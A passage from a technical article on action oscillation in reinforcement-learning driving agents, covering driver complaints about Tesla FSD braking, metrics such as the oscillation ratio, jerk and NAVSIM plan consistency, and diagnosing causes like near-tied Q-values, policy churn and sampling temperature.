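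The evidence for repeated braking is more recent and much weaker. The news site Electrek reports that drivers using version 14 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, released in October 2025, have complained of "brake stabbing", in which the car appears to hesitate and brakes and releases the brakes several times in quick succession. This resembles action oscillation more closely than a single slowdown does, but Electrek acknowledges that its evidence is anecdotal, and Tesla publishes no data that could confirm it.

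Tesla's release notes mention related behaviour but don't name hesitation or repeated braking as a fault. For a 2023 recall, Tesla changed how FSD slows down before stop signs to make the slowing feel more "natural", according to its *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10*. In its April 2026 notes, reproduced in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026), Tesla promised "increased decisiveness" in choosing a parking space. The version 15 improvements listed in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) cover speed handling, navigation and debris detection, but not indecision.

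There is no public evidence that any of these systems, or Pony.ai's, is a discrete-action reinforcement learner. Tesla uses reinforcement learning as one stage in training FSD, but the network may not choose from a short list of manoeuvres. The braking that NHTSA investigated may have had a different cause. Many drivers reported it in sunshine with shadows on the road, and some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with its move from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The complaints are still evidence of how people react to needless braking, whatever the cause.

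### Taking over and giving up

Drivers' most immediate reaction is to override the car. In the cases that NHTSA investigated, they typically pressed the accelerator to cancel the slowdown. This is a sensible response to a false alarm, but a driver who has done it ten times may do it again when the car is braking for a real hazard.

Developers can learn from such overrides only if they know why they happened. In version 14 of FSD, Tesla asked drivers who took over to choose between "Parking", "Navigation", "Critical" and "Other". None of these options identifies needless braking or hesitation. According to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026), the menu irritated many owners so much that they chose "Critical" every time, and Tesla dropped it in version 15. A team can better learn whether its agent's switching prompts takeovers by examining the actions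 the agent chose just before each one.

Passengers in a driverless taxi can't take over the driving, and can only choose another way to travel next time. Several of the riders in Guangzhou were already considering this. One said the car's cautious strategy might discourage them from using it when in a hurry, and another would accept its rigidity only with time to spare. They were complaining about slowness, which an oscillating agent may avoid because it can keep its speed while constantly switching lanes. But passengers who tolerate a slow car because it seems safe may be less patient with one whose driving seems indecisive.

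### A smooth ride can earn too much trust

Passengers can judge a car's smoothness within minutes, but not its crash rate. Of the 30 riders in Guangzhou, 11 increasingly trusted the car over a 40-minute ride, which is far too short to reveal a rare failure. Owners who use a system every day can't judge its crash rate either. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that the Tesla engineer Phil Duan said version 15 is 25 times safer than version 14, but that the difference is hard to notice on any single drive. By Tesla's count, cars using FSD travel about 6 million miles per major collision. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need 500 years to cover that distance.

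Excessive trust matters most when a person is supposed to supervise the car, as with FSD. Drivers who trust automation more tend to watch the road less. The Uber operator in Tempe was looking at her phone, and the car's steady driving gave her little warning.

Reducing action oscillation can lead drivers to trust an agent more than they should. Suppose an agent wavers in front of an obstacle because its estimates for passing left and right are poor. The wavering is unpleasant, but it may prompt a supervising driver to take the wheel. If an engineer adds a rule that makes the agent repeat its last action, the ride becomes smoother, but the estimates don't improve and the driver loses the warning. Researchers could test for this effect in a simulator by assigning drivers to the original or smoothed version, staging a hazard that neither version can handle, and timing how quickly the drivers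 take over.

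## Measuring oscillation

Total reward barely changes when an agent switches actions needlessly, so an engineer has to measure the switching separately. The simplest way is to count the decisions at which the action changes. This count is easy to misread, but several other measures can correct for this.

### The action oscillation ratio

Chen and colleagues define the *action oscillation ratio* of a policy $\pi$ as

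$$\xi(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[a_t \neq a_{t-1}]\right]$$

where $a_t$ is the action at decision $t$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. $\mathbb{E}_{\tau}$ is the average over drives. A drive with $T+1$ decisions has $T$ transitions between them, so the ratio runs from 0 (the action never changes) to 1 (it changes every time).

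Take two sequences of ten decisions, in which Keep stands for the Highway simulator's IDLE:

- **Sequence A:** Keep, Left, Keep, Left, Keep, Keep, Faster, Slower, Faster, Keep
- **Sequence B:** Keep, Keep, Keep, Left, Left, Left, Keep, Keep, Keep, Keep

In A, the action changes at 8 of the 9 transitions, which gives a ratio of 0.89. In B it changes at 2 of 9, which gives 0.22. An agent that picked uniformly at random among five actions would average 0.8.

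The definition is slightly inconsistent. When Chen and colleagues describe their evaluation, they divide the number of switches by the number of steps, not transitions, which would give 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. This lowers the ratio by only 2.5% over a 40-decision drive, but by more when a crash ends the drive early.

Crashes also distort the average because of how it is calculated. Chen and colleagues average the ratios from 20 test drives, so a short drive counts as much as a long one. Suppose an agent switches actions 4 times in a full 40-decision drive and 4 times in a drive that ends in a crash after 5 decisions. The mean of the two ratios is 0.55, but pooling all the transitions gives 0.19. Both numbers are correct, but readers need to know which one a paper reports.

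### Where the ratio misleads

If the car starts both sequences in the rightmost of four lanes at 25 m/s, the first half of sequence A produces two lane changes in the same direction, two seconds apart, because Keep lets a lane change continue in the Highway simulator. The three Lefts in sequence B can take the car across three lanes without a pause. B's ratio is a quarter of A's, but the car crosses more lanes in B. The only real back-and-forth in either sequence is A's Faster, Slower, Faster.

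If Keep meant "stay in the current lane" for another agent, each Keep in sequence A might cancel a lane change that had just begun. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without a description of what each action does.

Some actions have no effect, such as LANE_LEFT in the leftmost lane or, according to the Farama Foundation, FASTER at the maximum speed. If an agent in the leftmost lane alternates between IDLE and LANE_LEFT, its ratio is 1.0 even though the car drives straight. The simulator's `get_available_actions()` method lists the actions that would have an effect, so an engineer can call it before each decision and record any choice not on the list as IDLE.

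The ratio also does not measure the size of a change. A change from FASTER to SLOWER and a change from FASTER to IDLE each count as one switch, although the car brakes hard in the first case and continues towards the same target speed in the second.

More seriously, the ratio counts necessary switches the same as needless ones. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with frames from a drive on a two-way road, where the underlying policy chose a needless lane change to the right at step 12 and a necessary one to the left at step 24. If the agent had carried out both choices, each would have raised the ratio equally. An agent that never changes its action has a ratio of 0, even if it crashes into the vehicle ahead. Busy traffic also calls for more manoeuvres than an empty road, so a ratio measured at one traffic density is a poor guide to the ratio at another.

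Finally, the ratio depends on the decision interval. Suppose a car alternates between two actions every second. Its ratio is 1.0 if the agent decides once a second, but about 0.2 if it decides five times a second and still switches only once a second, although the car moves in exactly the same way. Logging the action at each of the simulator's 15 frames per second has a similar effect, and would reduce sequence A's ratio from 0.89 to about 0.05. Dividing the ratio by the decision interval avoids this, because it gives switches per second:

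$$f_{\text{switch}} = \frac{\xi}{\Delta t}$$

With one decision per second, a ratio of 0.22 means about 13 switches a minute. With five decisions per second, it means 66.

The ratio is still useful for comparing two policies with the same action set and decision interval in the same traffic. It is a poor basis for an absolute limit, such as a rule that no policy may exceed 0.2.

### Reversals and lane changes

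A simple way to find back-and-forth switching is to count the decisions at which the agent returns to the action it took two decisions earlier, after something different in between:

$$B = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\mathbf{1}[a_t = a_{t-2} \text{ and } a_t \neq a_{t-1}]$$

Sequence A has 4 such patterns among its 8 groups of three consecutive actions, and sequence B has none. However, 3 of A's 4 patterns consist of Keep and Left, which are part of ordinary lane changes in the Highway simulator.

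Counting reversals of the target lane avoids this mistake. Let $d_t$ be −1 if the target lane moves left at decision $t$, +1 if it moves right and 0 if it stays the same. The number of reversals within a window of $W$ decisions is

$$R_W = \sum_{t}\mathbf{1}[\,d_t\, d_{t-k} < 0 \text{ for some } k \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } W\,]$$

The product is negative only when the two movements have opposite directions. The same formula works for the target speed. With a window of three decisions, sequence A has no lane reversals and two speed reversals. Labels without a physical effect are not counted, because they don't change the target.

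The choice of window is a matter of judgement. A car that overtakes and returns to its lane also reverses its target, but usually after a longer time than a car that abandons a lane change. A window of a few seconds should therefore catch most abandoned lane changes and leave out most overtaking. An engineer can check this by watching a sample of drives with reversals inside and outside the window.

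*Lane changes per kilometre* is the number of lane changes $N$ divided by the distance $D$ in kilometres. Calculating it doesn't require the agent's action list, so it can also be used to compare the agent with human drivers on the same road. The car from the earlier example, which alternates between two lanes every second at 30 m/s, changes its target lane every 30 m, or about 33 times per kilometre. Counting the lane changes the agent starts separately from those the car completes shows how many were abandoned. In slow traffic, the car covers little distance and the figure rises steeply, so lane changes per minute is a better measure.

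| Measure | Sequence A | Sequence B |
|---|---|---|
| Action oscillation ratio | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Returns to the action before last | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Changes of target lane | 2 | 3 |
| Lane reversals | 0 | 0 |
| Speed reversals | 2 | 0 |
| Lane changes per kilometre | About 8 | 12 |

None of these measures identifies a needless lane change that the car completes and never reverses.

### Jerk and the smoothness score

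Jerk measures what the car does, so it takes account of the size of each change. From recorded accelerations $a_k$, taken $\delta$ seconds apart, it is

$$j_k = \frac{a_k - a_{k-1}}{\delta}$$

A test report can give the largest value, a high percentile or the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared value. The largest value shows the worst jolt, and the root mean square shows how rough the whole drive was.

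In a simple simulator, the measured jerk depends heavily on the sampling interval $\delta$. When the Highway simulator's agent picks FASTER at 25 m/s, the sudden acceleration produces a jerk of 125 m/s³ measured between two frames, but only 8.3 m/s³ measured between samples one second apart. A real engine would need time to build up the force, so neither number predicts what passengers would feel. Comparing a simulated jerk with a comfort limit makes sense only if the simulator models this delay and the engineer uses the same sampling and filtering that were used to set the limit. Jerk also can't be used to distinguish a needless jolt from an emergency stop.

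Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a score based on frequency. They developed it together with CAPS, a training penalty that makes a network's commands smoother, and used both on continuous controls such as a drone's motors. A Fourier transform splits the recorded command into waves of different frequencies, and the score is

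$$Sm = \frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i f_i$$

where $f_i$ is the frequency of the $i$-th wave, $M_i$ is its amplitude, $n$ is the number of waves and $f_s$ is the number of samples per second. A lower score means a smoother command.

A command that alternates at every sample has a frequency of half the sampling rate, the highest that a recording can show, and its score is $M/n$. A swing of the same size that takes ten samples to complete a cycle scores $M/(5n)$, one fifth as much. Earlier engineers looked for the strongest high-frequency peak. Mysore and colleagues found that fluctuations from neural networks are often spread over many frequencies without a clear peak, so they added up the whole spectrum instead.

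They warn that scores from different problems may not be comparable, and judging by the published numbers, scores from the same problem may not be either. They and Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, print the same formula and apply it to SAC agents in LunarLander, a simulated moon landing. The agents have almost the same average return, 278 and 280, but their smoothness scores, 0.008 and 0.296, differ by a factor of 36. This is probably because the formula doesn't specify how to scale $M_i$, and Fourier transform programs scale it differently. In *Image-Based Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Car Racing* (2022), CAPS lowered the steering score of a small racing car from 93 to 20, on a scale with no obvious relation to either of the others. The score is suitable for comparing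 policies within one experiment, with the same code and recordings of equal length.

When actions are discrete, an engineer should apply the score to the steering angle or the acceleration rather than to the action numbers, which are only labels. The Highway simulator, for example, numbers its actions from 0 for LANE_LEFT to 4 for SLOWER, with FASTER as 3. If the score were applied to these numbers, a change from FASTER to SLOWER would count as a quarter of the size of a change from LANE_LEFT to SLOWER. Even with steering angle or acceleration, a single abandoned lane change in a long drive hardly affects the score, so counting reversals is the better way to find it.

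### Flip-flop between near-equal plans

All the measures so far look only at what the agent or the car did. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, also uses the planner's own estimates. He studied a robot that plans routes across a grid, and describes *action flip-flop* as alternation of the first step between two nearly equivalent options while the world outside stays the same. His test looks at a sliding window of planning cycles for four signs:

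- The first step often differs from the previous plan's first step while the two best plans have nearly equal costs. The condition is $c_2 \leq (1+\eta)\,c_1$, where $c_1$ is the lowest cost, $c_2$ the second lowest and $\eta$ is 1 to 3%.
- The first steps follow an ABAB pattern.
- The planner keeps rewriting the beginning of its plan for a negligible improvement in cost.
- The robot gets closer to its goal only slowly although it replans often.

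The test requires at least two signs. An ABAB pattern with slow progress is enough, so near-equal costs aren't required, even though they are part of Howard's description of flip-flop.

The most useful sign of oscillation in a driving agent is that the actions it switches between have nearly equal values, because this helps to separate a needless switch from a reaction to a hazard. When a van pulls out in front, the value of staying at the same speed falls well below that of braking. Slow progress is a much less useful sign, because a car can switch lanes constantly while travelling at 30 m/s.

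The percentage limit needs adjusting for Q-values. The best two actions for the car behind the lorry differed in value by less than 0.1%. A 3% limit would also treat values of 25.00 and 24.25 as nearly equal, although their difference is three quarters of the highest reward the car can earn in a second. Adding a constant to every reward would change the percentage difference but not the agent's preferences. A fixed limit on the action gap, set relative to the reward for one decision, avoids both problems.

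Howard demonstrates the idea on small grids, and his thresholds have not been tested on roads. His method also relies on the agent's own value estimates. If a network wrongly gives two actions nearly the same value, a switch between them looks harmless even when one leads to a crash.

### Agreement between consecutive plans

Many driving planners produce a path for the next few seconds instead of a single action. Researchers can look for oscillation in such a planner by comparing each plan with the previous one.

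NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark built on recorded drives, did not at first measure whether a planner's consecutive plans agreed. In the original version, described in *NAVSIM* (2024), the planner makes one plan at the start of each scene, and the comfort score checks that plan's acceleration and jerk against fixed limits. A planner could swing left in one plan and right in the next and still get a full comfort score for both.

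Version 2 has two comfort tests. *History comfort* joins the new plan to the car's recorded past movement and checks the whole sequence against fixed limits. The Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS Metrics* page, which adapts the benchmark's score for its open-source driving software, lists limits of 2.40 m/s² for speeding up, 4.05 m/s² for braking and 8.37 m/s³ for total jerk. *Extended comfort* compares two plans made a short time apart, 0.5 seconds according to *FPD-Drive* (2026).

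A simulated controller first drives a model car along each four-second plan. The test then lines up the 3.5 seconds that the plans have in common and calculates the root-mean-square difference for each of four quantities $q$:

$$d_q = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{J}|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{J}}\left(q_{t,j} - q_{t-1,j}\right)^2}$$

Here $\mathcal{J}$ is the set of shared moments, and $q_{t,j}$ and $q_{t-1,j}$ are the values in the new and old plans at moment $j$. The pair of plans passes only if all four differences stay within their limits.

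| Quantity | Largest difference allowed |
|---|---|
| Acceleration | 0.7 m/s² |
| Jerk | 0.5 m/s³ |
| Yaw rate (how fast the car turns) | 0.1 rad/s |
| Yaw acceleration | 0.1 rad/s² |

*Code WAM* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) gives the same limits and specifies that the test uses the magnitudes of acceleration and jerk. If one plan speeds up at 2 m/s² and the next brakes at 2 m/s², the test therefore measures no difference in acceleration. Yaw rate keeps its sign, so the test is better at detecting a change from turning left to turning right.

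Chen, Wang and colleagues collected results from several planners, and these show how much the older comfort test missed. The figures are percentages, and the last column gives the overall version 2 score.

| Planner | Comfort, version 1 | History comfort | Extended comfort | Overall, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 100.0 | 98.3 | 87.2 | 76.7 |
| WoTE | 99.9 | 97.3 | 68.0 | 66.7 |
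| DriveVLA-W0 | 99.3 | 97.9 | 58.9 | 86.1 |
| World4Drive | 100.0 | 98.0 | 53.9 | 84.8 |
| CodeWAM | 100.0 | 98.0 | 87.9 | 92.1 |

World4Drive passed the original test every time, but almost half of its pairs of plans differed by more than the limits allow. It still scored higher overall than TransFuser, whose plans were far more consistent. Extended comfort has a weight of 2 out of 16 in the part of the score that measures driving quality, so a planner that fails it in every scene can still reach 87.5 out of 100.

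### The top-scored plan can be the inconsistent one

CodeWAM, the planner that Chen, Wang and colleagues built, generates candidate plans. A trained network predicts how each plan would turn out on the road, and a separate program calculates how smoothly the car could switch to it from the previous plan.

In each of seven example scenes, between 20 and 30 of the 34 candidates passed the continuity test, but the candidate that the network scored highest failed it. A planner that relied on the network's score alone would therefore have passed over smooth alternatives. Because the researchers selected these scenes as illustrations, the examples don't show how often this happens.

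In a larger experiment, Chen, Wang and colleagues took 64 candidate plans per scene from another planner, DrivoR, and let its network choose from random subsets of different sizes. They measured consistency as the share of 2,956 test frames in which the chosen plan agreed with the previous one.

| Candidates | Overall score, network alone | Consistency, network alone | Overall score, with continuity | Consistency, with continuity |
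|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.99 | 45.2% | 39.99 | 45.2% |
| 8 | 50.96 | 42.9% | 52.48 | 50.3% |
| 64 | 54.56 | 40.2% | 56.70 | 57.8% |

With more candidates, the network chose plans that it scored higher, but these were less often consistent with the previous plan. Adding continuity as a selection criterion reversed the decline in consistency and also raised the overall score. Part of that rise is automatic, because the overall score includes extended comfort. The experiment is still good evidence that a planner can become less consistent as its individual choices improve.

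Consistent planning does not guarantee good driving. In one right turn that Chen, Wang and colleagues show, a rival planner, SimWAM, failed two of the three continuity checks but scored 0.94 at one moment, against CodeWAM's 0.86. The comparison also covers only the plans themselves, since they did not move a real or simulated car from one decision to the next.

An agent that picks single actions has no explicit plan, but an engineer can construct one. The `predict_trajectory` function in the Farama Foundation's controller code simulates the car's path for a given list of actions. The engineer can assume that the agent will pick IDLE after its current action, predict the next four seconds, and compare the result with the prediction from the previous decision. For FASTER at 25 m/s followed by SLOWER a second later, the difference in acceleration over the three seconds that both predictions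 cover is roughly 1.6 m/s², more than twice the limit in NAVSIM. A single necessary FASTER after IDLE would also fail, so the size of the difference is more informative than a pass or fail. This comparison accounts for the size of each change and ignores actions that have no effect, but it can't show whether a change was necessary.

### A checklist for reporting

A published oscillation value should come with enough detail for another team to reproduce it. The list below gives the choices that affect the value most.

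- **Decision interval.** Keep it the same for all policies and state it with the result. Count changes once per decision, and give switches per minute as well as the ratio. If a method holds each action for several steps, state both the time between the agent's choices and the time between the logged actions.
- **Actions.** Describe what each action does, record unavailable actions as IDLE, and log the target lane and target speed. Use the actions that the car carried out, after any safety rule has changed them.
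- **Averaging.** State whether the ratio divides by transitions or steps, and whether it is a mean over drives or a pooled figure. Report drives that end in a crash separately.
- **Greedy and sampled runs.** Test the policy both ways, because random sampling adds switches of its own. The main result should come from the method that the car will use on the road.
- **Seeds.** Train each method several times with different random seeds and publish the result of every run. Chen and colleagues used five seeds, but their text says the shaded bands on their graphs show half a standard deviation and a caption says one, which makes the spread hard to judge.
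- **Scenes.** Test all policies in the same traffic from the same starting positions. *ExecDiffuser* offers a good model for the statistics: its confidence intervals come from resampling whole scenarios 10,000 times, with the planners matched scene by scene. Consecutive decisions in a drive depend on each other, so treating them as separate samples would make the result look far more certain than it is.
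- **Needed switches.** Label each switch as needed or needless, and report the two counts separately. The labelling rule should be fixed before anyone sees the results.

Assigning the labels takes the most work. People can do it by watching recordings, preferably without knowing which policy was driving. Two people should label the same sample to measure how often they agree.

Part of the labelling can be automated in a simulator. ExecDiffuser copied the state of the simulation at a given moment and ran every candidate plan from there for eight seconds under the same conditions. An engineer can similarly run two copies from each switch, one with the new action and one in which the car repeats the old action for a few seconds. The switch was needed if repeating the old action leads to a collision, a dangerously small gap or a clear loss of progress. If the two copies turn out almost equally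 well, the switch was probably needless. The other cars in the simulation may not react as human drivers would, so people should still check a sample of the labels, especially for switches close to another vehicle.

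## Finding out why the agent switches

Two agents with the same action oscillation ratio may need different repairs. If an agent switches because it draws its actions at random, an engineer can stop most of the switching without retraining. If it switches because its action list has gaps, improving the network won't help. Chen and colleagues attribute oscillation in DQN to approximation errors, incomplete observations and random sampling, and oscillation in SAC to these and the entropy bonus. Their experiments compare remedies but don't separate these causes.

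### Near-ties between actions

An action that lasts only a moment usually can't change the outcome of a drive by much, so its Q-value is close to that of every other action. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, show this with a short derivation. Let $\delta t$ be the decision interval, $r(s,a)$ the reward per second, $F(s,a)$ the rate at which action $a$ changes the state, and $V(s)$ the return expected from state $s$ under the policy. With $\gamma$ as the discount per second, the Q-value is

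$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a)\,\delta t + \gamma^{\delta t}\,V(s')$$

Over a short interval, the next state $s'$ differs from $s$ by about $F(s,a)\,\delta t$, so

$$V(s') \approx V(s) + \nabla V(s)\cdot F(s,a)\,\delta t$$

where $\nabla V(s)$ measures how the value changes as the state changes. Both actions have the large term $V(s)$ in common, and subtracting the Q-value of a second action $b$ removes it:

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) \approx \delta t\,\big[\,r(s,a) - r(s,b) + \nabla V(s)\cdot\big(F(s,a) - F(s,b)\big)\big]$$

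The terms in the brackets don't depend on $\delta t$, so halving the decision interval halves the action gap, while the values themselves stay about the same size. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues, 2024) states the result in terms of the action gap and names autonomous driving as one of the fields it affects.

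The car behind the lorry had an action gap of 0.02 with one decision per second. With five decisions per second, the gap would be about 0.004, while the action values themselves are about 25. Suppose the network's error in the difference between two actions' values is typically 0.005. It would nearly always rank the two actions correctly at one decision per second, but would often rank them wrongly at five. If the error also varies from one state to the next, the agent switches.

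These figures apply when the engineer scales the reward to the length of the interval. If the agent instead receives the full reward at every decision, the gap stays at 0.02 but the values grow to about 125. Either way, the gap is the same fraction of the value and equally hard for the network to detect.

The derivation also assumes that the value changes smoothly with the state. Tallec and colleagues point out that this assumption fails at the boundary between two kinds of outcome. If braking now avoids a collision and braking one interval later doesn't, the gap stays large however short the interval is. Lane commands are another partial exception, because the target lane stays the same until the agent changes it. The gap shrinks with the interval if the agent would correct a wrong choice at its next decision, but not if it would let the manoeuvre continue.

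Some networks learn the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. Wiltzer and colleagues prove that, as the interval between decisions gets shorter, the distance between two actions' distributions can shrink more slowly than the gap between their averages, in proportion to the square root of the interval. Cutting the interval to a quarter would then halve the distance between the distributions but reduce the gap between their averages to a quarter. An agent that picks the action with the highest average therefore still faces near-ties.

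To check for near-ties, an engineer can log the two highest Q-values at every decision and compare the gap between them at switches with the gap elsewhere. To test whether estimation errors cause the switching, the engineer can train several networks from different random seeds and choose the car's actions using the average of their Q-values. Averaging partly cancels independent errors, so if the agent switches less often, errors caused at least some of the switching.

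Measuring the true gap by simulation is much slower. If the return varies between drives with a standard deviation of 1, distinguishing a gap of 0.02 from zero would take about 20,000 drives for each action, although far fewer may be enough if both actions face exactly the same traffic. The network has to learn the same small difference from similarly noisy data.

### What policy churn reveals about the margins

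In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single training update changes the action a network rates highest. They compared two copies of the same network, one update apart, on states from the replay memory. In a typical DQN run on Atari games, one update changed the highest-rated action in about 10% of states. They had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median answer was 1,000.

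The changes continued after the agent had stopped improving. Late in training on Pong, where Chen and colleagues also saw needless switching, each update still changed the agent's preferred action in about 5% of states. A typical DQN training run has ten million updates, so at the average rate the preferred action in each state changes about a million times.

Schaul and colleagues found that most churn was between actions that aren't equivalent, so duplicate actions, such as two buttons with the same effect, don't explain most of it. Holding the training data or the learning targets fixed made little difference. Churn dropped sharply only when they replaced deep learning with a linear function of fixed features. It also fell under a training method that widens the action gap, which suggests that near-ties between action values are part of the cause.

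In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) explain how an update for one state affects others. If the training error for action $a$ in state $s$ is $\delta$ and the step size is $\eta$, the Q-value of another action $\bar a$ in another state $\bar s$ changes by about

$$\Delta Q(\bar s,\bar a) \approx \eta\,\delta\;\nabla_\theta Q(\bar s,\bar a)\cdot\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)$$

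where $\nabla_\theta Q$ is the direction in which the network's weights would have to move to raise that Q-value. If the two directions overlap, correcting one value also moves the other. In a small version of the game Breakout, the share of states with a changed best action grew as more updates separated the two copies. Tang and Berseth also found churn in three algorithms that train a separate policy network, including SAC. When they added a penalty on changes in states outside the training batch, churn fell and returns usually rose.

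Churn is a change in the chosen action between two versions of a network in the same state, while action oscillation is a change between consecutive states under one version. A deployed network usually has fixed weights, so it does not churn during a drive. A network can churn heavily in training and still drive steadily if each version ranks the actions the same way in neighbouring states. Schaul and colleagues distinguish churn from a third phenomenon, *policy oscillation*, in which training cycles endlessly through the same policies.

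Churn is still useful evidence about a finished agent. If one more training update would have changed the network's preferred action in a state, the network has little basis for its choice there. An engineer can save the last ten versions of the network from training and run them all on the recorded states of one drive. If the agent's switches cluster in states where the versions disagree, near-ties between actions are a likely cause.

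### Random sampling

The amount of switching that sampling causes can be calculated. Suppose SAC has learned its action probabilities correctly, the best two actions differ in value by $\Delta$, and the others are clearly worse. At temperature $\alpha$, the better action has the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\alpha}}$$

and two consecutive draws differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. For a difference of 0.05, this gives:

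| Temperature | Better action | Other action | Steps with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 47% |
| 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 39% |
| 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 14% |
| 0.01 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1.3% |

A temperature is high or low only relative to the action gap. Suppose an engineer sets it to 0.01, sees almost no switching at one decision per second, and then retrains the agent to decide five times a second, with the reward scaled to match. The gap shrinks from 0.05 to about 0.01, and at the same temperature the agent now switches at 39% of its decisions, or about twice a second.

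Learning the temperature can make switching worse. *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2022) describes Christodoulou's entropy target, 98% of the maximum, as typical for discrete actions. A five-action policy that meets this target by slightly favouring one action over four equally likely alternatives switches at about 78% of steps, almost as often as an agent that picks at random. *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) replaces the constant target with one that changes on a schedule during training. When Chen and colleagues varied their agent's temperature on a two-way road, lower settings gave less oscillation and a higher return.

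When sampling causes the switches, they occur at irregular moments, with frequencies that match the policy's probabilities. The engineer can test for this by repeating the same drives with greedy execution. Greedy driving takes the car into different situations, so the engineer should also feed the recorded states of the sampled drive to the network and note its most likely action in each. If that action stays the same where the car's actions switched, sampling caused the switches. Any switching that remains under greedy execution needs another explanation.

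### Sharp boundaries with noisy or missing information

Greedy execution divides the possible states into regions, each with one preferred action. When the car's state is near a boundary between two regions, a small error in a measured distance can put it on the wrong side. How easily this happens depends on the action gap and on how sharply the network's outputs change with its inputs.

A *Lipschitz bound* $L$ limits this steepness, so that the outputs never change by more than $L$ times the change in the inputs. The difference between two of the outputs can then change by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L$ times the input error. For an action gap $g$, the preferred action therefore can't change as long as the error is smaller than

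$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

A near-tie is easier to flip when the network is steeper. With a gap of 0.02 and $L=1$, the choice is safe against errors up to 0.014, in the units of the network's inputs, but with $L=10$ it is safe only up to 0.0014.

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) compared ordinary networks with Lipschitz-bounded ones. In a task that involved swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there, the ordinary policy had sharp boundaries at which the motor's push reversed direction, while a bounded policy changed the push gradually. Despite this difference, their test rewards were almost the same, −153 and −157. When the researchers added small, deliberately chosen measurement errors, the ordinary policy could no longer hold the pendulum up, while the bounded one kept it up with only a slight wobble.

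The other task was Pong, where the agent chooses from a list of bat movements. An ordinary network lost after the researchers added very slight random noise to the picture, while a bounded network lost only when the noise was strong enough to make the game hard for a human. Barbara and colleagues measured scores, not action changes, so their results show that small input errors can lead to damaging choices, but not how many of those errors made the agent switch actions.

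Missing information can have the same effect as noise. If a lorry hides another car for a second, the agent's preferred action may change when the car disappears and again when it reappears. Other drivers' intentions are never included in the state, so the network must infer them from small movements that are easy to misread.

In these cases, the switches follow small fluctuations in the input. To test for noise, an engineer can copy one recorded state a thousand times, add realistic sensor errors to each copy and count how many copies receive a different action. Shuffling the order of the vehicles in the table will show whether the network changes its action when only the order changes. To test whether hidden vehicles cause the switching, the engineer can repeat a simulated drive with every nearby vehicle visible. Sensor noise can't explain switching in a simulator that reports exact positions,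 although it may cause more switching on a real road.

### An action list that is too coarse

An agent sometimes switches because none of its actions is the right one. Suppose a car needs a steady acceleration of 0.3 m/s² and the agent can choose only −1, 0 or +1. It can average this by choosing +1 three times in every ten one-second decisions and 0 for the rest. If it spreads them out, as in 0, +1, 0, 0, +1, 0, 0, 0, +1, 0, the speed stays within 0.5 m/s of the ideal, but the action changes six times. Grouping the three together reduces the changes to two, but the car gets up to 2.1 m/s ahead of the ideal speed. Frequent switching is therefore the better choice if the reward depends on keeping close to the ideal speed.

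The Highway simulator creates the same problem with its target speeds of 20, 25 and 30 m/s. A car behind a lorry travelling at 27 m/s can't match the lorry's speed, so an agent that stays in its lane has to alternate between targets of 25 and 30 m/s and is not making a mistake by doing so.

If an agent switches fast enough, the car's motion approaches that of the average action, much as a thermostat keeps a room's temperature nearly steady by turning a heater on and off. Tallec and colleagues prove a version of this for agents that choose partly at random, showing that the agent's path becomes predictable as the time between decisions shrinks towards zero. At one decision per second, however, the car responds to each command before the next one arrives, so its passengers feel every change.

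Research on robot simulations confirms that agents lose little reward when they choose from a coarse list of actions. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* reports that agents could solve many standard tasks almost optimally by switching between the two extremes of each control, but warns that this behaviour could damage real machines. In *Growing Q-Networks*, Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024) likewise note that coarse actions don't visibly lower performance when the reward doesn't penalise actions.

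A longer list of actions reduces the forced alternation, but it may create more near-ties between Q-values. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026) gave simulated robots up to nine settings for each joint and removed those with low Q-values during training. The kept and removed settings had nearly identical Q-values, and leaving out the removal step changed the return by at most 1.1%. However, these Q-values were averages over many states, so two settings with similar averages could still have differed in a particular state.

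In forced alternation, the agent switches regularly between neighbouring actions while their average stays nearly constant. To test for it without retraining, the engineer can run the car behind a lorry travelling at 25 m/s, a speed on the agent's action list, and then behind one at 27 m/s, which isn't on the list. If the agent alternates only behind the faster lorry, the action list is the likely cause.

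### Two equally good ways round

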